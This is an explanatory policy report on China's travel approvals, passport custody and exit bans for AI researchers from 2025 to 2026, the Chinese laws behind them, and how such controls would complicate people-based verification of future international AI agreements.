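# State restrictions on overseas travel and foreign contact for AI researchers

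## What are exit controls on researchers, and why do they matter for AI treaties?

Researchers at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad if the authorities consider their AI work strategically important. The requirement became public in May 2026 through *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on anonymous sources.

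An exit control is any state measure that limits a person's freedom to leave the country, from informal advice against travel to an outright ban. The Chinese government has for years applied such controls to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, but has only recently extended them to the staff of private AI companies. This matters for AI treaties because governments may one day agree to limit AI development, and several proposed ways of checking compliance depend on asking the people who do the work, which is harder if they cannot travel or talk freely to foreigners.

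### Forms of exit control

The weakest form of exit control is advice. Officials tell a person that a trip would be unwise, but no rule stops the person from going. In 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban the trips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Straits Times. Any consequences of ignoring such advice come later, perhaps in the person's career or their company's dealings with ministries, and are hard for outsiders to estimate.

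A duty to report goes one step further. Travellers must tell the authorities about a trip beforehand and, if there is a debriefing, answer questions on return about whom they met and what they discussed. They still decide for themselves whether to go. Some Chinese AI engineers had to report their trips before the approval rule arrived, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* describes them as having been free to go abroad as needed. Travellers do lose privacy under a reporting duty. They can still have a quiet conversation in a hotel lobby, but if they face a debriefing, they must either report it or lie about it.

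Under passport custody, an employer or agency keeps a person's passport and releases it only for approved trips. Chinese state-owned enterprises do this with their senior executives and with Communist Party officials. Approved travel is largely unaffected, but someone who suddenly decides to leave the country has no passport to travel on.

An approval requirement requires a person to get official permission before each trip abroad. The state can then allow one conference and refuse another, and it can keep somebody at home for years without announcing a ban. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, September 2026) reported that some spouses and children now need approval as well, even for short trips. A researcher whose family has to stay behind may not feel free to remain abroad, or to speak openly while there, even if the trip is approved.

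An exit ban stops a named person from leaving a country, and border officers enforce it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta. A person under an exit ban alone can still live at home, go to work, publish papers, answer email and receive foreign visitors.

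Seclusion at a closed site removes most of researchers' remaining contact with outsiders. The state houses them where outsiders cannot enter and controls their communication with the outside world. They can talk to colleagues at the site, the officials who run it, and few others. Neither Bloomberg report describes anything like this for Chinese AI staff.

This ranking applies to one person on one trip and is a poor guide to the total effect of a country's controls. A ban on two founders affects far fewer people than an approval requirement for the senior staff of a whole industry. Advice can also work like a rule if it comes from a ministry whose goodwill a company needs. It is also hard to tell from outside who is covered. Chinese authorities reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, not only by seniority or employer, so a foreign colleague cannot tell from a job title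 who needs permission.

### Contact restrictions

A contact restriction limits meetings or communication with foreigners, or requires a person to report them. It needs separate treatment from exit controls because either can exist without the other. For example, one scientist may be allowed to fly to a conference but told to discuss only the published paper, while another who is banned from leaving the country may still hold video calls with a co-author abroad.

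Secrecy law can have much the same effect as a contact restriction. Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that the US Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default. Weapons designers must keep that information secret even when they travel abroad.

Exit controls and contact restrictions limit what outsiders can learn about a country's AI work in different ways. An exit control prevents meetings abroad, where a host government can offer privacy and protection. A contact restriction can prevent a conversation anywhere, or make it too guarded to be of much use. Together, they leave outsiders with much less information than either would alone.

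### Why an AI agreement would need checking

The AI agreements discussed here are still proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, explains why states would want to verify an agreement before relying on it. Advanced AI might make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or humans might lose control of a highly capable system, and either harm would cross borders. If one state takes precautions and its rival takes none, the first state weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from its rival's systems. Each side therefore has reason to hold back only if it can establish that the other is holding back too. The history of arms control suggests that rivals can cooperate against a shared and extreme threat, but they may do so only if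 they can check on each other.

Much work on verification starts with chips, because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised ones in data centres that use a great deal of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require states to declare every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) According to the commentary, intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s. For smaller ones, the draft relies on domestic authorities working with international inspectors. This safeguard is weak if the state itself is cheating. The commentary acknowledges that a country could deliberately undermine its own search, and proposes intelligence gathering and short-notice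 inspections as further checks.

Research on new methods can require even fewer chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes more computing power and is easier to detect, but the earlier stages could pass unnoticed.

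A state that hides AI development from the other parties to an agreement forbidding or limiting it needs researchers as well as chips, at least for now. Those researchers have former colleagues, publication records and their own opinions about the work. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

### People-based verification

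People-based verification, which Baker and colleagues call personnel-based verification, checks compliance through the people who do the work. The premise is that a large group will struggle to collude without somebody disclosing or leaking the secret. Three of the six layers of verification in their scheme use this approach. The other three rely on security features inside AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and most of that technology still needs years of work or large-scale installation. Talking to people needs no new hardware, so states could begin on short notice.

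Whistleblower programs give employees a safe way to report violations and an incentive to do so. The RAND paper proposes that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifying side, because ordinary tools for private online communication do not protect someone whose computer the state has tampered with or whose room it is filming. Employees could also confidentially review some of their employer's claims to the verifier, since someone who knows of no violation may still notice that a claim is false.

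Interviews can expose a violation even when the interviewee doesn't intend to reveal it. Inspectors question staff and compare their answers, and people who have agreed on a false story may fail to keep it consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview personnel at the facilities they visit. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends holding interviews in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. If the location is abroad, exit controls could prevent the interviewee from getting there.

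States already use national intelligence to watch each other, by recruiting human sources, intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks. This overlaps with what arms control treaties call national technical means, a state's own tools for checking compliance, such as satellites and signals interception. Treaties from SALT I, the US–Soviet missile agreement of 1972, to New START expressly permit these means and forbid the parties to interfere with them. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely to some extent on countries with stronger ones. For instance, if the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third country might trust each to watch the other.

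The three mechanisms vary widely in how much cooperation they need from the inspected state. Formal interviews require it, because the state has to let inspectors meet its staff. A whistleblower program can run without it, though Baker and colleagues warn that important parts, such as regular meetings with employees, cannot. Intelligence work may succeed without any cooperation, but it is the most adversarial of the three, and other countries have more trouble confirming its findings.

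Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, and note that a violator could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group kept under surveillance. They think countermeasures exist, but they do not claim that whistleblowing incentives would overcome a major effort by a state to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. Their analysis concerns work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which typically involves hundreds of people. They doubt that people-based methods would work for small-scale use of a powerful model, because so few people need to know. When a project uses few chips, monitoring the hardware reveals the least, and the project may also involve few people from whom a verifier could learn about it.

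Automation could shrink the group further. The RAND paper and Scher both expect AI systems to take over more of the research, and Scher points out that once AI can do all of it, a covert program would need only computing power. Some people would probably remain, including managers and data-centre staff, but fewer would be AI researchers.

### Three questions about talent

Talent visibility is how much an outside observer can know about who a country's AI researchers are, where they are, and what they are working on.

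To interview staff, a verifier needs their names and a way to confirm that the people who turn up are the real employees. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a list of employees with publication records and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, and checking whether the headcount is normal for the work. To look for a covert program, a verifier also needs to know where people are working. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to frontier AI or to chip design and manufacturing, to confirm that none has joined a secret national project. A list of names is of little use for this unless someone also notices when a person on it leaves their known job.

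A researcher's current work is usually the hardest fact to establish about them, and a name and address are not enough to determine it. A well-known professor may switch to secret work without changing offices. In other cases, a company may advertise exactly what an engineer builds, even though she has never published and is unknown outside the company.

Exit controls do not equally affect what observers can learn about researchers' identity, location and work. An exit ban on a famous founder leaves the founder's identity known and, if anything, makes the founder easier to locate by narrowing the search to one country. Observers lose the founder's conversations abroad, which are mostly about the work. Seclusion can hide both location and work, and it can also hide the identity of people the state recruits before they have published anything.

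### Motive and effect

The reported motives for China's controls are commercial and strategic, and nothing in the press reports suggests that China adopted them to conceal a breach of an AI agreement. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributes the 2025 advice to worries about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. The Business Times says the later measures are meant to stop critical know-how from reaching the United States. These worries have some basis in the market for researchers, where Meta has offered $100 million bonuses to hire experts from other companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

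Exit controls make researchers less visible abroad, whatever the state's motive. A researcher kept at home because the authorities fear they will take a job in California misses a meeting abroad just as one kept at home to protect a secret program does. A state that began by guarding its companies' know-how would also have two of the things that the violator in the RAND paper's caveat needs, a list of its most important people and a say over their travel.

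Controls can also have unintended effects. Both Bloomberg reports raise the possibility that engineers with global ambitions will go abroad earlier in their careers, before the restrictions reach them. That would put some talent where foreigners can easily see it. Restrictions on researchers can also help verification if inspectors are involved in them. Scher's catalogue of possible measures includes secure workplaces without personal devices, where monitoring could stop researchers from doing forbidden work on the side. A similar workplace controlled solely by the host state would make verification harder.

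A verifier has to be careful about what it infers when a state refuses access to its AI researchers. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate. That presumption is weaker for AI researchers if their government was already stopping them from travelling abroad, for other reasons, before any agreement existed.

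## What has China imposed on AI staff since 2025?

Most public information about China's controls on AI staff comes from five reports by the Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg. The first appeared on 28 February 2025 and the most recent on 28 September 2026. Over that period, the reported measures grew from advice about certain destinations into a permission rule that covers some executives' spouses and children. Most of the details come from anonymous sources. Many online articles are second-hand summaries, and a few get important facts wrong.

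### February 2025: advice to avoid the United States

The Wall Street Journal reported the advice to avoid the United States, citing people familiar with the matter, and *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarised its report for Reuters. The advice also covered travel to US allies, and it applied to executives in other sensitive industries such as robotics, who were to go only if absolutely necessary. Officials instructed those who did go to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, to brief the authorities on what they had done and whom they had met.

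According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, a South Korean account of the same report, authorities issued the instructions in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. Officials in the places where the industry is concentrated therefore seem to have passed the advice to companies. None of the summaries mentions a written national rule behind it.

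According to the Journal's sources, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another large Chinese AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The cancelled visit is better evidence that the advice had an effect, because the sources link it to an instruction. Timsina gives no reason for Liang's absence, which may have been unrelated to the advice. The cancellation also means that officials were intervening in individual trips before anyone reported a general policy.

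Foreign researchers could still travel to China. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said participants from around the world were welcome at an AI summit China planned to hold that summer. Foreign researchers could still meet Chinese colleagues, but were more likely to have to go to China to do so.

### March 2025: passports at DeepSeek

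DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that it said rivalled the best American systems at a much lower cost. Two months later, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cited three people familiar with the company as saying that its executives had forbidden some of its model developers to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

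*DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, NDTV's summary of the same report, says that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* quotes The Information's explanation that staff might leak confidential information amounting to commercial or even state secrets.

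It is unclear how many people handed over their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that DeepSeek had about 130 staff at the time and High-Flyer about 200. The Information mentioned only "some" DeepSeek employees in research and development, so the number at DeepSeek was presumably well below 130. That is a small number for a national policy, but the group may have included most of the people who knew how R1 was made.

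The more important uncertainty is who made the decision. The Information attributed the restriction to company executives, and High-Flyer had its own reason to impose one, since competitors might try to hire the team behind a famous model. There are also signs of official involvement. The Wall Street Journal had reported weeks earlier that authorities in Zhejiang were advising AI executives against travel, and the provincial government was vetting DeepSeek's investors at about the same time. The mention of state secrets also suggests that the restriction was meant to protect more than the company's interests.

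The Decoder described the origin of the restrictions as unconfirmed, and no later report has confirmed it. The known facts are consistent with either a hint from provincial officials or a decision by the company alone. It is also unclear whether High-Flyer still holds the DeepSeek passports, because Bloomberg's two reports in 2026 do not mention them.

### March 2026: the exit bans on two Manus founders

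Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. The company started in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment.

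In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both normally worked in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The Financial Times, which broke the story, cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The authorities had not charged either man.

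*China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, a Reuters report published by Mint, adds that the two could still travel within China. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and the Ministry of Public Security did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Meta said only that the transaction complied with the law.

On 27 April the planning agency's foreign investment review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be an independent company again. That same week, Beijing was planning to lift the travel bans once the companies had unwound the sale, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese account of another Financial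 Times report. Xiao had told employees that he expected to return to Singapore soon.

*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, published by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on 8 October 2026, cites a person with knowledge of the matter as saying that the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both men. Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and he was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus launched a new version of its product. His ban therefore lasted less than seven months.

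This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the authorities used the bans to get the sale reversed and did not intend to keep the two men in China permanently. The bans may instead have ended because undoing the deal left the investigation without a purpose, and officials no longer needed to question the founders. Under either explanation, the Manus bans differ from the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported two months after the founders' summons. The bans applied to named people and ended with a particular dispute, while the approval requirement depends on a person's work and has no known end date.

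The case also shows that exit bans only work on people who are in the country. Xiao and Ji were living abroad, and China could stop them from leaving only once they had come to Beijing for a meeting. Other Chinese founders overseas may think harder before accepting an invitation to a similar meeting.

### May 2026: approval before travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported on the approval requirement for strategically important AI staff. According to the reprint in The Straits Times, the authorities had already informed some start-up founders, researchers and executives. The sources did not make clear how widely the requirement would spread through the industry, or which roles and levels of seniority it would eventually include.

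The new rule required travellers to get approval for trips that they had previously needed, at most, to report. It also seems to have applied to more countries. The 2025 advice was about the United States and its allies, whereas Bloomberg described an approval requirement for overseas travel in general.

The report refers to "relevant authorities" without naming the agency that grants permission, and it does not give the usual decision time or the refusal rate. The rule comes close to a ban if officials refuse most conference trips, but if they approve nearly every application within a week, it is an inconvenience that also gives the state a record of researchers' movements.

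*China restricts travel for top AI talent*, a Fortune newsletter item (Nusca, 2026), adds that the long-standing practice of holding employees' passports at state-owned enterprises also applies to academics and public-sector employees. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, nor did Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### September 2026: families

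Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the restrictions had reached the families of certain AI and chip executives. Agencies had begun informing people, including prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. According to the text in The Business Times, the rule covers direct relatives of people whose work the government considers paramount to state security. This criterion is narrower than the one reported in May, which was strategic importance. The sources could not say whether the rule applies to the family of everyone who needs approval for their own trips.

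Few people are known to be affected. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that government departments had told several people that their relatives would need clearance. The plan is to add more people over time. The ministry again did not respond to a fax.

The September rule on families resembles rules that already apply to the families of nuclear scientists and other long-restricted groups. In May, the authorities had likewise applied an existing practice to private companies. The family rule is separate from State Council Order No. 841, the regulation on exit bans that took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported on the order that day.

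News organisations have not reported a further travel measure since then, but in October 2026 the government proposed new controls on AI technology. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. For products above certain performance thresholds, the draft would restrict transfers of source code and model weights, the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves. The draft targets technology rather than people, but it addresses the same worry about losing know-how to foreign competitors.

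### How strong is the evidence?

Much of the coverage that appears to confirm these restrictions repeats other outlets' reporting. Reuters, The Decoder, The Asia Business Daily and GZERO Media (2025) all described the advice to avoid the United States, but they were summarising the same Wall Street Journal article. Fortune's item on the May 2026 rule likewise relied on Bloomberg.

The original reports support each other to some extent. Four newsrooms have described measures that fit together, and both the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg mention the duty to report trips. This would be more persuasive if the newsrooms were known to have different sources, but the sources are anonymous, so an outsider cannot rule out that some of them spoke to more than one newsroom. The anonymity is understandable. Bloomberg's sources asked for it because the subject is sensitive, and a Chinese executive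 who openly discussed the travel list might have trouble getting later trips approved.

Chinese officials' silence is weak evidence either way. In 2025 the State Council Information Office did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the industry ministry twice did not answer faxes from Bloomberg. A government that wanted to keep such a policy quiet would not respond, but government offices also ignore many questions about inaccurate stories.

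Anonymous reporting on closely related matters has been fairly accurate. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering adding AI agents to its export-control list, and the October draft covers them. In August it reported that Beijing planned to lift the bans on the Manus founders, which matches what Lianhe Zaobao found in October. Neither case tests Bloomberg's account of the approval requirement, but both are some reason to take anonymous sources seriously.

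The Manus bans are the best supported of these measures. They concern two named men, they arose from an investigation that the government acknowledged, and Xiao's return to Singapore was publicly visible. An approval requirement probably also exists for at least some private-sector staff, given two detailed Bloomberg reports four months apart. The number of people it covers is unknown. Neither report cites a written order or identifies a researcher whose application the authorities refused.

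Some secondary accounts are more definite than the original reports, particularly about DeepSeek. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then a few lines later that High-Flyer did. ForkLog also describes the measure as an order from the authorities and says High-Flyer was forced to keep the passports. The Information's opening attributes the travel restriction to company executives and only the screening of investors to the provincial government.

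The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, misdates the start of the controls at DeepSeek. It says they began "earlier this year", in March, shortly after the release of R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, and NDTV and others were already reporting on the passports in March 2025. The mistake makes the policy seem to have spread from one company to the whole industry in about two months, when fourteen months passed between The Information's report and Bloomberg's.

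The same article also attributes to Bloomberg the claim that top engineers at several companies are surrendering their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's text, as reprinted in The Straits Times, mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises; for private companies, it describes an approval requirement. The Next Web may have merged the DeepSeek story with the new one. It also reports that the number of researchers affected is growing towards several thousand, but gives no source, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how many people are on the list.

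### Reported motives

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that officials gave the 2025 advice partly because they feared leaks and the loss of skilled people. According to The Decoder, the sources also said that officials worried American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences.

Another fear was that a foreign government would detain an executive and use the person as a bargaining chip, as happened, on this view, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, in 2018 at the request of the United States. This would mean the advice protected the traveller as well as the state. The fear is a plausible reason to tell a well-known founder to avoid the United States and its allies, the countries most likely to make such an arrest.

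The fear of detention explains the later measures less well. A general approval requirement also covers travel to countries that are unlikely to hand anyone over to the United States. Officials could still use it to block only the risky destinations, so this fear may be part of the motive. Fear of arrests alone is a weaker explanation for making DeepSeek's engineers hand in their passports, since most of them would have little value as bargaining chips. Holding their passports makes more sense as a precaution against resignations and leaks.

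The family rule also looks more like a way to make sure people return. Spouses and children usually know little about how to train a model, so they are unlikely to leak technical secrets. An executive whose family needs permission to leave will find it harder to emigrate without warning. This is an inference from how the rule works, as none of Bloomberg's sources explained why relatives were included.

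The Business Times says that the sale of Manus to Meta intensified officials' fear of losing technology and talent, although Bloomberg's sources said the travel restrictions were not necessarily linked to it. According to The Next Web, the planning agency and other bodies also told leading AI companies in late April 2026 to reject American capital unless they had prior clearance. If a foreign company can obtain the same know-how by buying a start-up, investing in it or hiring its engineers, a state that wants to prevent the transfer has reason to restrict all three.

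Keeping staff in the country need not contradict publishing models for anyone to download, although The Decoder remarks on the contrast between the passport measure and DeepSeek's reputation for openness. Published weights let others use a finished model, but they do not reveal which experiments failed, how the team prepared the data or what it plans to build next. Engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. The October draft makes a similar distinction by exempting open-source technology and research already in the public domain.

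### Recruitment and departures

Bloomberg's May report warned that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. This is plausible if the authorities add people to the list as their work becomes important, because ambitious engineers then have a reason to leave while they are still too junior to be listed. People who already live abroad have a reason not to return, and after the Manus case they may hesitate even to visit.

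If many people reasoned like this, the policy would partly defeat itself, because the state would keep the researchers who know today's secrets but lose some of those who would have made the next discoveries. The harm would depend on how quickly technical knowledge becomes outdated. In a field where methods change every few months, keeping a secret for five years may be worth much less than keeping a talented young researcher.

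AI staff also have good reasons to stay, because Chinese companies are producing competitive models and have money to hire. Manus was recruiting only weeks after its founders had been under exit bans. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the company raised more than $500 million at a $4 billion valuation, then advertised 17 positions, all in Beijing, to applicants in China and abroad. Xiao said that around a thousand CVs arrived within a day of the September product launch. The bans do not seem to have deterred candidates, although Manus builds on existing models rather than training its own large ones, so its applicants may not be the people the state most wants to keep.

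No report so far identifies an AI researcher who left China early because of the controls, or who went abroad with permission and did not return. The documented effects on travel are the cancelled visit to the United States in 2024, the months when Xiao and Ji could not leave China, and perhaps Liang's absence from Paris. Since his release, Xiao has travelled to Singapore and back.

General migration figures do not measure the effect of the advice. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, but gives no separate figure for people from China. The period also begins about eight years before the first report of the advice, so other causes could account for most of the fall.

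The lack of known departures is only weak evidence against the objection. The approval requirement had been public for about four months when Bloomberg reported its extension to families, and people usually need longer than that to arrange a job and a visa in another country. Anyone who leaves because of the controls would be unwise to announce it if they have relatives in China. The first people to leave would also be students and junior engineers, whose names foreign journalists are unlikely to know.

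## What does Chinese law allow the authorities to do?

Bloomberg's reports on the approval requirement cite no written order, so the requirement's legal basis is unknown. But Chinese law gives officials several ways to keep a researcher in the country. Some depend on the researcher's job, and others on what the researcher has done or might do.

### The 2013 law on leaving the country

The *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, took effect on 1 July 2013. It is better known in English as the Exit and Entry Administration Law. Article 3 commits the state to protecting citizens' lawful rights and interests in leaving and entering the country. Article 9 requires citizens to apply for a passport or another travel document, according to the English text in China Daily's *Exit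 and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

Article 12 lists the people who may not leave. Most of its grounds concern ordinary law enforcement, such as an unfinished prison sentence, a criminal investigation or a court order in a civil case. The fifth ground is the most important for AI staff. It allows a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, to stop a citizen who may endanger national security and interests. The ban has no fixed length, and the citizen need not have broken any rule, so officials could stop a researcher purely because of what they fear the person might do abroad.

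The authorities can stop some researchers with foreign passports from leaving China. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, says that Article 28 lets them stop foreigners from leaving who are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or who are barred from leaving by another law or regulation. CISTEC thinks the article could apply to foreigners who violate export-control rules.

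### Staff with access to state secrets

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people whose posts give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The authorities must refuse permission if they think a trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. The law sorts these staff into three classes by how much secret material they handle.

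After employees with secret clearance leave their jobs, the rules still limit their new employment and foreign travel for a period. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after that period ends.

These rules apply only where state secrets are involved, which are different from a company's trade secrets. State secrets can include scientific and technical information, so an AI method could qualify. A private company can come under the rules if it takes on classified work, for example for the military. Most engineers at a chatbot company are presumably not covered unless the state has classified some of their work. It is not publicly known how many AI staff at private companies hold posts covered by the rules.

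### Order No. 841

The State Council issued Order No. 841 on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The order supplements the 2013 law and has 19 articles, of which four matter most to researchers. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets the Chinese text of these articles beside an English translation.

Under Article 2, immigration officers are to remind travellers to take care in high-risk countries and, when necessary, dissuade them from visiting places with the highest risk rating or frequent incidents that seriously threaten personal safety. The dangers listed include war, crime, natural disasters and epidemics, but not the loss of technology to a foreign company, so the article offers little support for telling AI researchers to avoid the United States. The 2025 advice also came well before the order.

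Article 3 requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave. Officers may question them and ask for documents and electronic data. A researcher, for example, might have to show a conference programme or correspondence with the organisers. Anyone who wrote an invitation letter must help to verify it. If a traveller lies or submits false papers, the authorities can refuse to issue travel documents or stop the person from leaving. The article does not give the authorities the same power over someone who honestly states a purpose they consider unlawful, although they may have other grounds for stopping that person.

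Article 4 allows exit bans on three grounds, the third of which is new and concerns technology. The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department may forbid a citizen to leave if the person violates rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough.

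Each of the three grounds in Article 4 requires that the person has done something unlawful. The wording therefore does not support CISTEC's broader reading, which treats the article as a clear legal basis for bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken export-control or similar rules. That broader power comes from Article 12 of the 2013 law, and it already existed when the authorities stopped the Manus founders in March 2026, four months before the State Council issued the order.

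The first ground in Article 4 applies only after a person has served administrative detention, a short period in custody that the police can impose as a penalty without a trial. The technology ground does not mention any earlier penalty or court judgment, so a department could perhaps decide for itself that an engineer had broken the rules and ban the engineer from leaving on that basis.

Article 6 requires the deciding authority to tell the person in writing about the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and how to challenge it, unless notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. Song and Guan describe the notice as coming before the restriction, but Article 6 does not specify when the person must receive it. Border officers tell a traveller only what the deciding authority has included in its notice to the officers.

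### How long a ban may last

The length of a ban depends on the ground in Article 4:

| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from the person's return to China |
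| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department | No length stated |

Some press accounts are unclear about whether the technology ground has a fixed time limit. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) gives the limit of six months to three years for unlawful activity abroad, then introduces the technology ground with the word "similarly", so a reader could easily think the same limit applies. Song and Guan find no fixed term for the technology ground, nor does the law firm Greenberg Traurig in the National Law Review, and the Chinese text supports their reading.

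The law sets no maximum length for a ban on this ground, whereas the other two kinds of ban end after three years at most. Officials could still lift a ban on this ground after a few weeks.

### The reported approval lists

There is no evidence that the approval lists rest on Order No. 841. Bloomberg reported the approval requirement in May 2026, about two months before the State Council issued the order. Song and Guan also find that the order does not create a new system of permission to leave, and that an employer's approval procedures and custody of passports have a different legal basis from an exit ban.

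Song and Guan explain that travelling without the employer's approval is usually an internal disciplinary matter for a public official. Border officers can enforce an exit restriction only when a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. An employer's approval does not protect a traveller from a ban that another body has imposed.

The existing rules on officials' private travel also do not clearly cover the people Bloomberg described. The rules apply to public officials, who include civil servants and managers of state-owned enterprises, but an engineer at a private AI company does not obviously belong in either group. The State Secrets Law would be a better basis for restricting those who hold secret posts. For the others, officials may be threatening to use Article 12 of the 2013 law, or relying only on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with them.

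The requirement for relatives is even harder to derive from the order, because all three grounds in Article 4 concern the banned person's own conduct. A spouse who has never worked in technology would not meet any of them just by being married to a founder.

### The draft export catalogue

The technology ground for an exit ban applies only to someone who has broken a rule, so its reach depends on which technology transfers the rules restrict. The Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 entries, including the 23 on AI. If it adopts them, an engineer could become liable to an exit ban for sharing technology that could previously be exported freely, without any change in travel law.

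Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibited AI entries and 17 restricted ones, which would require an export licence. The prohibited entries include certain tools that generate malicious code and high-performance agents for sensitive settings such as defence. The restricted entry most relevant to researchers at the leading companies covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, this includes training optimisation, weights and source code.

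A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests. The first is that its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. ChinaTalk notes that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached that level, and that the largest had used about a fifth of it. The second is that the model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had that many, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

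The third test is the least predictable. It covers models ranked in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and different rankings often disagree. A company's model might therefore be restricted because it did well on a fairly narrow benchmark.

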